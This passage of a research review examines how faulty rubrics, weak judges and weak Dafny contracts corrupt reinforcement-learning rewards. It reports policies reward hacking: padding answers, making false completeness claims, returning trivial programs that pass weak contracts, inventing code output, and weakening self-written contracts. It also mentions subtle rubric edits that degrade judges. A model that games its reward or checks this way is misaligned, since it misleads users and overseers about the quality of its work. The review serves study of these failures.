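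The second range overstates how much is wrong, because a criterion counts as invented if the experts didn't write it, even if it is sensible. Longer rubrics also raise the invented share. Most expert rubrics have four to six items, while three of the methods average 13 or more. A 15-item rubric that matched all five of an expert's criteria once each would still have an invented share of 67%. But length doesn't explain the results for the method with the shortest rubrics, which averaged 4.4 items. It missed 65% of the experts' criteria, and 54% of its own were invented.

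Some omissions reverse which of two responses scores higher. One prompt asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to the format of MongoDB, another database system, and handles "all the cases". Handling every case isn't realistic, so the experts' rubric requires the response to acknowledge this, define which queries it supports, and write code for those. The generated rubric requires the code to handle "all the cases" and to use a particular software library and design pattern, which the user didn't request. Under this rubric, a response that admits the limit and offers a converter for some queries scores lower than a partial converter that claims to handle everything. A policy trained on it would get more reward for making the false claim.

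Both parts of translation error occur here. The generator added the library. "All the cases" matches the prompt's wording, but the user presumably wants working code and an honest account of what it can't do. The same problem arises when a user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The generated rubric checks only the arithmetic, so a response that assumes 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails.

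The difference was largest on the roughly 80 pairs about safety. Judges chose correctly 25% to 39% of the time with generated rubrics and 89% to 95% of the time with experts' rubrics. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the experts' criteria stated when a model should refuse, which the generated ones rarely did.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) gives an example of a different fault. In the prompt, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. Qwen3-14B wrote ten criteria from this prompt. Five add points, 17 in total, including 5 for recommending immediate transfer to a better-equipped facility. The other five subtract points, also 17 in total, but they describe good behaviour. One subtracts 5 points from a response that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications", and another subtracts 4 for not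 downplaying the urgency.

If the judge reads these criteria literally, an ideal answer earns 17/34 = 0.5 under the formula above, while an answer that gives all the good advice but also commits all five errors earns 1. Mahmoud and colleagues use grading instructions that require this literal reading, since the judge must say whether a criterion applies, not whether the response is good.

Reversed signs may be common in that model's rubrics. Dhole and Agichtein had a judge score physicians' answers to 300 HealthBench prompts, on a scale that subtracts points for faults. The average was 0.366 with physicians' rubrics and −0.035 with rubrics generated from the prompt alone. Reversed signs would explain much of that gap, though other problems with the rubrics could contribute. When the generator could see physicians' rubrics for similar questions, the average rose to 0.408, close to the average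 with physicians' rubrics. The improved rubric for the woman in labour still contains one reversed criterion.

### Credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet

A good rubric still needs a judge to apply it. Mahmoud and colleagues measured checker error and translation error separately in the same training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's rubrics for 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same responses against the same rubrics, so any difference in marks comes from the judging.

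On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. Their main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine under the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini.

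Part of the rise could be chance. Responses vary between checks, so the judge would wrongly credit a few new criteria even if the policy had stopped learning. Once real progress ends, these errors make up a larger share of the new credit. But other measures also show the problem. GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising until about the end of training, while the panel's reward levelled off partway. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 31.6%.

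The lower rates are harder to interpret. On a separate set of responses marked by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the 15% to 28% could therefore be mistakes by the panel.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly credited criteria into three kinds:

- In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. Crediting the unsafe bicarbonate answer for showing the calculation, without the reduced dose, would be a mistake of this kind.
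- In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when the response only implied it or left it out.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, with nearly the same proportion of each kind. A better judge therefore makes fewer mistakes of every kind. The generator could also help by splitting compound criteria in two, so that the judge would have no partial match to accept.

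Judges can also make errors when they mark many criteria together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion shifts depending on which others it marks at the same time. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges mark the whole rubric at once. When the judges marked each criterion separately on the medical test set, their agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points, so this interference was probably a minor factor in these runs.

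### Detecting the problem without a panel

Running three leading models over every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. A program then computes how probable those responses are under the same policy, with and without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [log p(y | prompt) − log p(y | prompt and rubric)]

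The gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write, from the prompt alone, what it would write if it could read the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could stop training when the gap peaks, a point that the training judge's own reward doesn't reveal.

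When the untrained medical policy was shown the rubric, the panel gave it a score of 0.75. Without the rubric, the run with the weak judge never scored above 0.38. The policy could already meet most of the criteria when given them, so much of what it had to learn in training was which criteria a rubric was likely to contain.

The gap can't be used to detect translation error, because it is measured with the rubric as the target. If the rubric leaves out accuracy or brevity, the gap can shrink while answers become less accurate or longer. In both runs with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training.

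### Better marking, worse answers

Answers did get worse in those runs. For the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained policy's responses with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without it.

Without the rubric, the judges also rated each response from 1 to 7.

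| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

When the policy was trained on generated rubrics, its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, because an extra sentence might meet another criterion and rarely lowered the score. With constraint checks, answers had shrunk because each extra sentence was another chance to break a rule. In the rubrics for 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the policy's success on criteria for including something rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success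 on criteria for being correct or leaving something out fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that it met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

This imbalance is a plausible cause, but the evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline disappeared, and they ran each configuration only once. The instructions for judging without a rubric may also have lowered the ratings of long answers, because they require a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The number of false claims rose with the total number of claims, but meeting more of the inclusion criteria was not associated with a higher proportion of false claims. Part of the fall in factual correctness therefore reflects longer answers with about the same error rate. The additional false statements could still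 leave a patient who has to act on the answer worse off.

This affects how to interpret the earlier successes, which rely heavily on HealthBench. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but 76.1% of their weight also goes to including something. The medical policy in the table gained about ten points on HealthBench during the same run in which the judges' overall rating fell. Their overall rating for answers to HealthBench prompts fell less, from 4.64 to 4.41. So HealthBench scores can rise while answers get worse, and the gains reported for RubricHub don't rule that out. Gunjal and colleagues have some independent evidence that training with rubrics helps. It improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to a relative 7% over training with an overall rating.

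Adding penalties for faults, the natural remedy, has not worked so far. In the RubricHub experiments, penalties lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2% to 63.2%. Li and colleagues dropped them because the judge marked negative criteria poorly, so filling a gap in the rubric can add checker error. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing penalties made no difference. They suggest that a useful penalty has to anticipate the policy's likely mistakes, which is hard for a generator. But both groups measured success on HealthBench, where padding barely lowers the score, so their results can't show whether penalties would have kept the answers shorter and more accurate.

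### Poor rubrics and the case for correcting them

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu et al., 2026) found that a poor rubric can be worse than none. In its experiments, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B chose the better of two responses on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and on PPE, which contains human preferences from chatbot conversations.

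| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample responses in view | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone reduced the judge's accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Adding sample responses recovered most of that loss, but the judge was still slightly more accurate with no rubric in three of the four columns. Refined rubrics were the only ones that improved accuracy in all four.

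The refinement starts from eight sample responses. If more than two of them meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. The procedure then removes criteria that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's, removes duplicates, and reduces the weight of criteria that tend to agree. Shen and colleagues justify this with an upper bound on the probability that the weighted criteria pick the wrong response:

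P(error) ≤ exp(−Δ² / 2V)

Here Δ is the weighted sum of how strongly each criterion points to the better response, and V is the variance of the criteria's combined errors. Compared with one criterion, ten equally good criteria with independent errors multiply Δ² by 100 and V by 10, so the exponent is ten times as large. Ten rewordings of one criterion multiply both by 100, so the exponent doesn't change. A rubric can do harm if it includes a criterion that points to the worse response, because that criterion reduces Δ.

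A weakness of the filter is that it assumes GPT-4o's response is better than that of the much smaller Llama 3 8B. If GPT-4o claimed to convert all SQL queries and the smaller model admitted that it couldn't, the filter would discard the criterion that rewards honesty.

These results seem to conflict with two earlier ones. Generated rubrics improved accuracy on RubricBench, and rubrics written from the question alone beat an overall rating as a training reward. RubricBench favours any rubric to some extent, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that mislead a judge relying on appearances. The training result comes from HealthBench, which rewards responses for including content, much as the rubrics do. None of these studies used judges without a rubric to compare a policy trained on rubrics with one trained on overall ratings, so it is still unclear whether a poor rubric is also worse than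 none for training.

The main argument for rubrics is that people can read and correct them. Anyone who reads the rubric for the woman in labour can see that it deducts points for good advice, and can fix it by changing five signs. *PReMISE* (2026) gives the example of a criterion requiring answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge using it may favour a well-written reply that promises customers 60 days to return a product when the shop's policy allows 30. The paper's method measures how a judge behaves under a rubric, edits the wording where it fails, and measures again.

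Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research, accept these advantages but conclude that rubrics below a certain quality are harmful. Editing a rubric carefully would not remove some of the limits they describe. One is a theorem that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true objective that does not correlate with the list's scores. This is an argument against using one list for every task, and writing a new rubric for each prompt avoids this problem. A more practical concern comes from legal work, where rubric scores in one benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.150 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.908 for direct comparisons between answers. Legal experts seem to recognise a better answer without being able to break its quality into separate criteria.

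Readers can also miss a fault in a readable rubric. The survey describes an attack that makes small, natural-looking edits to a rubric. The edits reduced a judge's accuracy in a chosen subject by up to 27.9%, while its results on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. If a developer trains a policy on preferences labelled with the edited rubric, restoring the original wording doesn't undo what the policy has learned.

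The volume of text is another obstacle. RubricHub has roughly 30,000 medical prompts with more than 30 criteria each, or about 900,000 criteria. Reading them all once, at ten seconds per criterion, would take 2,500 hours. For comparison, HealthBench needed 262 physicians for about 48,600 criteria.

Checking a sample of rubrics is enough to find faults that recur throughout a dataset. Mahmoud and colleagues found the imbalance between including and avoiding content by examining the rubrics of 500 prompts, and reversed signs would show up in an even smaller sample. But checking a sample can't establish whether a particular rubric outside it lacks the condition that matters, such as the interest rate. Methods such as RubricArmor, Rubric Dropout and MetaRubric, which a later section covers, try to deal with faulty rubrics without a person reading each one.

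## Program specifications written from a description

Even when a rubric lists exactly what an answer needs, a judge can mark the answer wrongly. For computer programs, software called a verifier nearly eliminates this risk by proving that a program meets its specification on every possible input. As with Lean, nearly all the remaining errors are in the specification.

A programming language with a built-in verifier is called verification-aware. This research usually uses Dafny, and Verus serves the same purpose for Rust programs. A Dafny program begins with a two-part contract. The precondition, marked `requires`, states what must be true of the input, and the postcondition, marked `ensures`, states what must then be true of the output. The verifier turns the program and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver.

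For the request "sort this list", an intent parser might write this contract, which a policy could then complete with the single line between the braces:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires the output b to be in order, meaning that if position i comes before position j, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. There is no precondition because any list can be sorted. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. The verifier accepts the program because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

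The contract must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. In Dafny this is `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, where a multiset records how often each number occurs. Weaker conditions would allow some wrong outputs, for example on the input 3, 1, 3.

| Condition added to "the output is in order" | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| None | The empty list |
| Same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
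| Same numbers, ignoring repeats | 1, 3 |
| Same length and same numbers, ignoring repeats | 1, 1, 3 |
| A rearrangement of the input | None |

The two conditions together allow only one output for whole numbers, but for emails sorted by date, they don't determine which of two emails from the same day comes first.

Preconditions can also be wrong. A contract doesn't constrain what a program does on inputs that its precondition excludes, so any program satisfies a contract with `requires false`. The opposite mistake is to require the largest number in a list without excluding the empty list, which has no largest number. No program can meet that contract, so even correct programs get no reward. A postcondition that is too weak or a precondition that is too strict therefore produces false positives, and the reverse mistakes produce false negatives.

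*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example with both mistakes that let bad programs pass. The program should return the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The contract requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list, so 100 would be accepted for 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. The precondition excludes empty lists, so the contract doesn't cover the −1 case.

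### The intent gap

Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. The gap existed long before AI, but Lahiri argues that AI makes it worse because models write code faster than people can review it and make mistakes that look plausible. Lahiri proposes putting a checkable specification, at one of four levels, between the request and the code.

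| Level | Example | What it catches | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Sorting 3, 1, 2 must give 1, 2, 3 | Errors on the inputs listed | A few examples for the user to approve |
| Code contracts | A check after every call that the output is in order | Errors on inputs that occur in use, when they occur | Some running time |
| Logical contracts | The two `ensures` lines above | Errors on every possible input | A fuller specification and a proof |
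| Special-purpose languages | A complete description of a data format | Coding errors, since a compiler generates the code | A language and a verified compiler for each field |

The effort required rises steeply towards the bottom of the table. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 220 hours for two computer scientists to write formal specifications for 50 beginner-level programs. It puts the proof of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, at about 20 person-years.

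Lahiri's example of the last level is 3DGen, in which AI models translate the prose of internet standards into a language for describing data formats. A verified compiler then turns each description into a program that reads the format. 3DGen has produced such programs for 20 network formats. If the models mistranslated a standard, the compiled program would contain the same mistake.

A higher level gives a stronger guarantee that the code meets the specification, but doesn't make the specification more faithful. The one-line Dafny contract for sorting is at the third level and accepts a program that always returns an empty list. The single test in the first row rejects that program, but would accept one that always returns 1, 2, 3. The next section covers this weakness of test suites.

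### Postconditions that catch real bugs

Lahiri reports that postconditions generated by language models caught one in eight real bugs, and takes this as evidence that the models can write useful specifications. The figure comes from *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), which tested models that are now several generations old.

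The study used 525 past bugs in Java projects and the 840 methods (named blocks of code) that programmers had changed to fix them. GPT-4 and an open model, StarChat, wrote postconditions from each method's comments and the surrounding code. Each model was given two prompts, one with the buggy method's code and one without, and wrote ten postconditions per method for each prompt. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if the fixed method satisfied it in every test and the buggy one violated it in at least one.

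The models caught 64 bugs (12.2%) across all four set-ups combined. The best single set-up, GPT-4 shown the buggy code, caught 47 (9%).

One of these bugs was in a method that wraps text. The method's comment gives the number of characters per line, but the code indented later lines without allowing for the extra width, so they came out too long. GPT-4, given the comment but not the code, wrote a postcondition that no line may exceed that number of characters.

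A method that deleted all the text would also satisfy that postcondition. This doesn't matter for finding bugs, because even a single condition is useful if correct code always meets it and faulty code sometimes breaks it. But a training reward needs conditions that together exclude everything the user doesn't want. The 64 bugs therefore show that generated postconditions capture part of the user's intent, but not enough for a reward.

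In a second experiment, on 164 short Python problems, Endres and colleagues found that narrower postconditions were more often correct but rejected fewer faulty programs. When they asked GPT-4 for a postcondition without limiting its scope, 63% were correct, and the correct ones rejected an average of 85% of a set of faulty programs. When they asked it to cover only one aspect of the problem, 77% were correct, but the correct ones rejected an average of only 52%. They sorted 900 of these narrower postconditions by hand, and 47% included a check on the type of the result, such as whether it is a whole number. Postconditions with a type check rejected 27% of faulty programs on average. A pipeline that keeps only postconditions which known-good code satisfies would therefore tend to collect weak ones.

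On the Java methods, many postconditions rejected correct code and would have penalised correct programs if used as rewards. In the best set-up, 73% compiled and 39% were correct, so the fixed code violated nearly half of those that compiled.

Lahiri adds that the 64 bugs include some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions by observing a program as it runs. Daikon distinguished the buggy version from the fixed one for only 3 of 101 bugs, and for two of those three it used an incorrect condition. But Endres and colleagues chose those 101 bugs because either the language models or another tool had already caught them, so the comparison leaves out any bugs that only Daikon would have found.

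Newer models still write many unfaithful specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications for programming-contest problems. Tests showed that 191 of the 527 that compiled (36%) disagreed with the problem. *AxDafny* (2026) reports a much lower rate for specifications that a model helped to write, where a model judge flagged 14 of 250 (5.6%) as mismatches. But that project also reviewed its specifications by hand, and a judge can miss mistakes. The judge in *Verus-SpecGym* accepted 49 of the 191 specifications that testing had rejected.

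### Full reward without the intended algorithm

The clearest record of a policy exploiting weak contracts is Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B to write Dafny programs, using 618 tasks for training and 265 for testing. Each prompt contained a description of a programming problem, a Dafny contract and an empty method to fill in.

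The tasks came from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). Vericoding means generating verified code from a formal specification. Language models had translated the problems into Dafny, and a model judge had compared the translations with their sources. The researchers read a random sample of the translated specifications and still found "a handful" that allowed trivial solutions.

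Tan's reward was 1 if the program passed the verifier, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. A program also scored 0 if it altered the contract or used a command that switches off the proof, so the policy couldn't earn reward by tampering with the specification.

The average reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Because the reward includes the 0.1 credits, the share of programs that passed at the peak was between 53%, if every failing program built, and 58%, if none did. Tan then read the logged outputs for five test tasks and identified three patterns.

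| Pattern | What the policy did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial specification | Returned 0 for a task called "Cowbell Packing", whose contract required only a result of at least 0 | Specification |
| Leaked answer | Called a function in the contract that already computed the required farm area | Specification |
| Code that merely builds | Settled on templates that built but failed verification | Partial credit of 0.1 |

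The cowbell program's full reward is a false positive caused by a translation error. The policy had the description in its prompt and still returned 0, which is weak evidence against the hope that a model will follow the request when the reward is faulty. The evidence is weak because a model of this size may not have been able to solve the problem.

The description may matter little even to stronger models. Bursuc and colleagues found that adding it to the prompt didn't significantly improve success rates, which makes sense because the verifier checks only the contract. Their headline success rate of 82% in Dafny therefore counts any program that satisfies its contract, even if the contract is weak.

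The farm-area program differs in that it gives the right answer. The contract defined a function equal to ab − a − b + 1 for a farm of a by b, and required the program's result to equal that function. The program would satisfy a user who wanted to compute the area, and is a failure only for Tan, who wanted the policy to learn to work out algorithms. As with AlphaProof's mistranslated theorems, the harm is that the policy trains on a poor exercise. But leaking the answer in the contract also makes the proof nearly worthless, since it compares the program with a copy of itself. If the translator had left out the "+ 1", the policy would have returned the wrong area and still earned full reward.

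A program that builds but fails the contract still earns a partial credit of 0.1, which is a deliberate checker error. Training compares eight programs written for the same prompt. If any of them passes the verifier, the average reward is at least 0.125, so training makes the programs that earned 0.1 less likely. The partial credit therefore encourages failing programs only on tasks where all eight fail. Tan says the initial experiment would not have been trainable without partial credit.

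Five tasks out of 265 are too few to show how much of the reward came from weak contracts, but a later step gives a rough idea. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score every Dafny task in the benchmark for faithfulness, leakage and difficulty, and kept those with adequate scores. Of the 677 tasks in the collection behind the first run, 196 (29%) passed. The rest weren't all badly specified, because the filter also removed easy tasks, and the model's scores could be wrong.

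On filtered tasks from the whole benchmark, the same kind of training raised the average reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but the reward then fell to 0.097. Tan's summary contrasts that final figure with 31.1% for a later run in which the policy received the verifier's error messages and had up to four attempts. The later run also used a model with about four times as many parameters, so the improvement can't be attributed to the feedback alone.

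Weak contracts have more influence on training than their number suggests. A group of eight programs teaches the policy something only if their rewards differ. Tan gives the probability of this, counting only whether each program passes, as

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

where p is the chance that one program passes. Suppose an untrained policy passes 0.3% of the time on a faithful task and 30% of the time on one with a trivial solution. Their groups are then informative 2.4% and 94% of the time, so the weak task provides a learning signal about 40 times as often. Early in training, the policy learns mostly from the tasks that are easiest to exploit.

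### Policies that write their own contracts

Tan's policy could not change the contract it was given, but a policy that writes the contract can introduce the weakness itself when its reward depends on verification.

Yan and colleagues trained models to add contracts to existing Dafny code. When they rewarded only correct syntax and successful verification, the share of contracts that passed rose, but the share at least as strong as a reference contract kept falling. The models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove. An extra reward for matching or exceeding the reference stopped the decline but slightly lowered the verification rate.

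The scoring scheme that Huang and colleagues use for the same task shows why weakening a contract can raise a model's score. A contract gets 0.05 if it can be extracted from the model's output, 0.15 if it compiles and 0.30 if it verifies. The remaining 0.50 depends on how many wrong outputs it rejects. The contract `ensures true`, which permits any output, would score 0.50, while a detailed contract that compiles but that the verifier can't prove would score 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give such empty contracts zero.

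Both projects treat the existing code as correct, so a contract that accurately describes a bug can earn full reward. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested what models do when the code and the written requirement disagree. The models wrote a valid specification consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Among the specifications that let faulty code pass, more described the faulty behaviour than were merely too weak. An intent parser that reads both a request and a draft program could therefore turn the draft's mistakes into the objective.

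### Whether a proof makes a weak specification more dangerous

A passed proof can discourage people from looking further. In *The proof is in the spec*, an article from a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how readers reacted to an engineer's post about finding bugs with AI-written proofs. Some concluded that verification was now "a prompt away".

The verifier's consistency also makes a weak contract easy to exploit. A person or a model judge would probably object eventually to a packing program that always returns 0, but Dafny accepts it every time, so the reward doesn't push the policy towards a real solution. Tan's reward curve seemed to show progress, and Tan discovered the problem by reading individual programs.

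The same certainty makes the fault easier to find. If rubric training rewards a bad answer, the cause may be the rubric or the judge, but if Dafny accepts a program that always returns 0, the place to look is the contract. The cowbell contract has a single `ensures` line, which requires only that the result be at least 0. Anyone who knows the task can see that this doesn't describe what the program should do, without reading the program or the proof.

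Reviewers can miss a gap in a contract that looks complete. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) examines a contract that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear twice. Researchers had labelled it "strong", their top grade. But it doesn't require every shared element to be in the result, so an empty list passes. Replacing `==>` ("only if") with `<==>` ("if and only if") fixes this. Of the 64 contracts that the paper's automated method could check, at least three with the top grade were too weak.

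Those researchers had only two short conditions to read. Contracts for real software are longer. Tolmach and Klaus note that the specification for seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of code, took years of expert work.

A proof probably reduces the danger when someone carefully reads the contract for a single program, because the reader can concentrate on a few lines. It probably increases the danger in training, because the share of programs that pass is easy to report and can be computed without anyone reading the contracts. None of these studies measured whether people read a contract less carefully once a proof has passed, so the argument that they do rests on anecdotes.

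In Tan's case, someone could have read all 618 contracts in the training set in about ten hours, at one minute each. They would probably have noticed contracts as empty as the cowbell one, but could easily have missed a `==>` that should have been `<==>`.

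## Which reward errors a model learns from

Tan's policy learned to return 0 for the cowbell task, but other models have trained on many wrong rewards and ended up almost as accurate as models trained on correct ones. How much reward errors affect a model depends more on their pattern than on their number.

Most experiments on this question add errors to the checker and leave the specification unchanged. Their results still apply to intent parsers, because the policy receives only the reward. If a flight that arrives after noon earns a reward of 1, the update is the same whether the parser dropped "before noon" or the checker misread the arrival time.

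### How a wrong verdict changes the update

The usual RLVR method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns the comparison with the group's average into a number called the advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The sign of the advantage determines whether a response becomes more or less likely, and its size determines how strong the push is.

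Suppose a policy writes four responses. One is correct, two are wrong but get credit, and one is wrong and gets none. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the mean is 0.75. The variance is (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²)/4 = 0.1875, which gives a standard deviation of 0.43. The three credited responses each get an advantage of +0.58, and the uncredited response gets −1.73.

| Response | Advantage with a correct checker | Advantage with the faulty checker |
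|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| Wrong but credited (two responses, each) | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Wrong and not credited | −0.58 | −1.73 |

The update reinforces each of the two wrong answers the checker credited as strongly as the correct one, which gets only a third of the reinforcement it would get from a correct checker. If both wrong answers ignore the arrival time, the update reinforces that error twice as much in total as the correct answer.

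Once all four responses earn 1, every advantage is zero and learning from that prompt stops, even if most of the answers are wrong.

### Errors planted in a correct checker

Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested which errors have lasting effects by adding known faults to an otherwise perfect checker. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. At each of 500 training steps, the model generated four responses to each of 64 new problems. The main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, started at roughly 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with the fault-free checker.

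Some of the planted errors were random, so the checker credited or rejected a fixed share of answers by chance. Others were systematic and depended on a property of the response. For example, the checker might reject correct answers that used a particular formula marker, accept answers within 10% of the true value, or accept any response containing a chosen word. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on 500 new problems.

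| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Credits half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Credits answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Credits any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
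| Credits any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors and systematic false negatives as a delay, because accuracy rises more slowly but ends up at a similar level. This understates the effect on OLMo3, whose accuracy was 80.0%, 13.5 points below the clean run. More training might have closed the gap, but a developer with a fixed budget would have a worse model.

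Systematic false negatives slow learning because the policy first has to find a way around them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to insert repeated English words that got past the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Measured by accuracy, this is only a delay, but someone who asks a question in English and gets an answer in Chinese would consider it a lasting fault. An intent parser that adds an unwanted requirement could have a similar effect. For example, if a rubric requires a particular software library, the policy may learn to use that library while still writing code that works.

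With systematic false positives, accuracy either plateaus early or collapses. When the checker accepted approximate answers, it credited nearly every response by about step 50, leaving little to learn from. Rewarding "Certainly" also produced a plateau, while rewarding "python" destroyed the models' ability to do the task. The pattern was the same across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

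### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an ordinary solution, and the arithmetic that followed was mostly correct. Policies rewarded for "python" wrote code for the calculation and then made up its output, since they had no way to run it. In one example, the true answer was 79.637 and the response gave −33.0534.

The advantage formula helps to explain the collapse. Suppose three of the four responses contain invented Python output and the fourth works through the sum. If the fourth response is correct, all four earn a reward of 1 and nothing changes. If it contains a slip, its advantage is −1.73 and the other three get +0.58. Training on such a group can therefore make careful arithmetic less likely, but never more likely. Rewarding "Certainly" doesn't create this conflict because a response can include the word and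 still do the sum properly.

Egashira and colleagues measure the conflict with what they call conditional advantage. They take the untrained model's responses that contain a phrase, calculate the advantage each would get from a correct checker, and average the results. A positive value means that responses with the phrase are right more often than the others. They then trained OLMo3 separately on 51 phrases, crediting any response that contained the chosen phrase. These four runs are typical:

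| Credited phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Share correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding phrases that go with correct work led to a plateau. Rewarding phrases that go with poor work led to a collapse if the phrases were common at the start, and did little harm if they were rare. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy rewarded for it ended up repeating the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but disappeared from the responses. Training has fewer chances to reinforce a rare phrase before correct arithmetic becomes common. With four responses per problem, a phrase found in 12.8% of responses appears at least once for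 42% of problems, while one found in 5.9% appears at least once for 22%.

The checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. The "python" checker made few mistakes at first because few responses contained the word. In another test, Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted approximate answers to accept only those on one side of the true value. The changed checker credited fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models were worse, probably because the reward pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

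The same error can also affect two models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so rewarding that word had no effect. But rewarding approximate answers, which had only limited the other models' improvement, made its accuracy fall.

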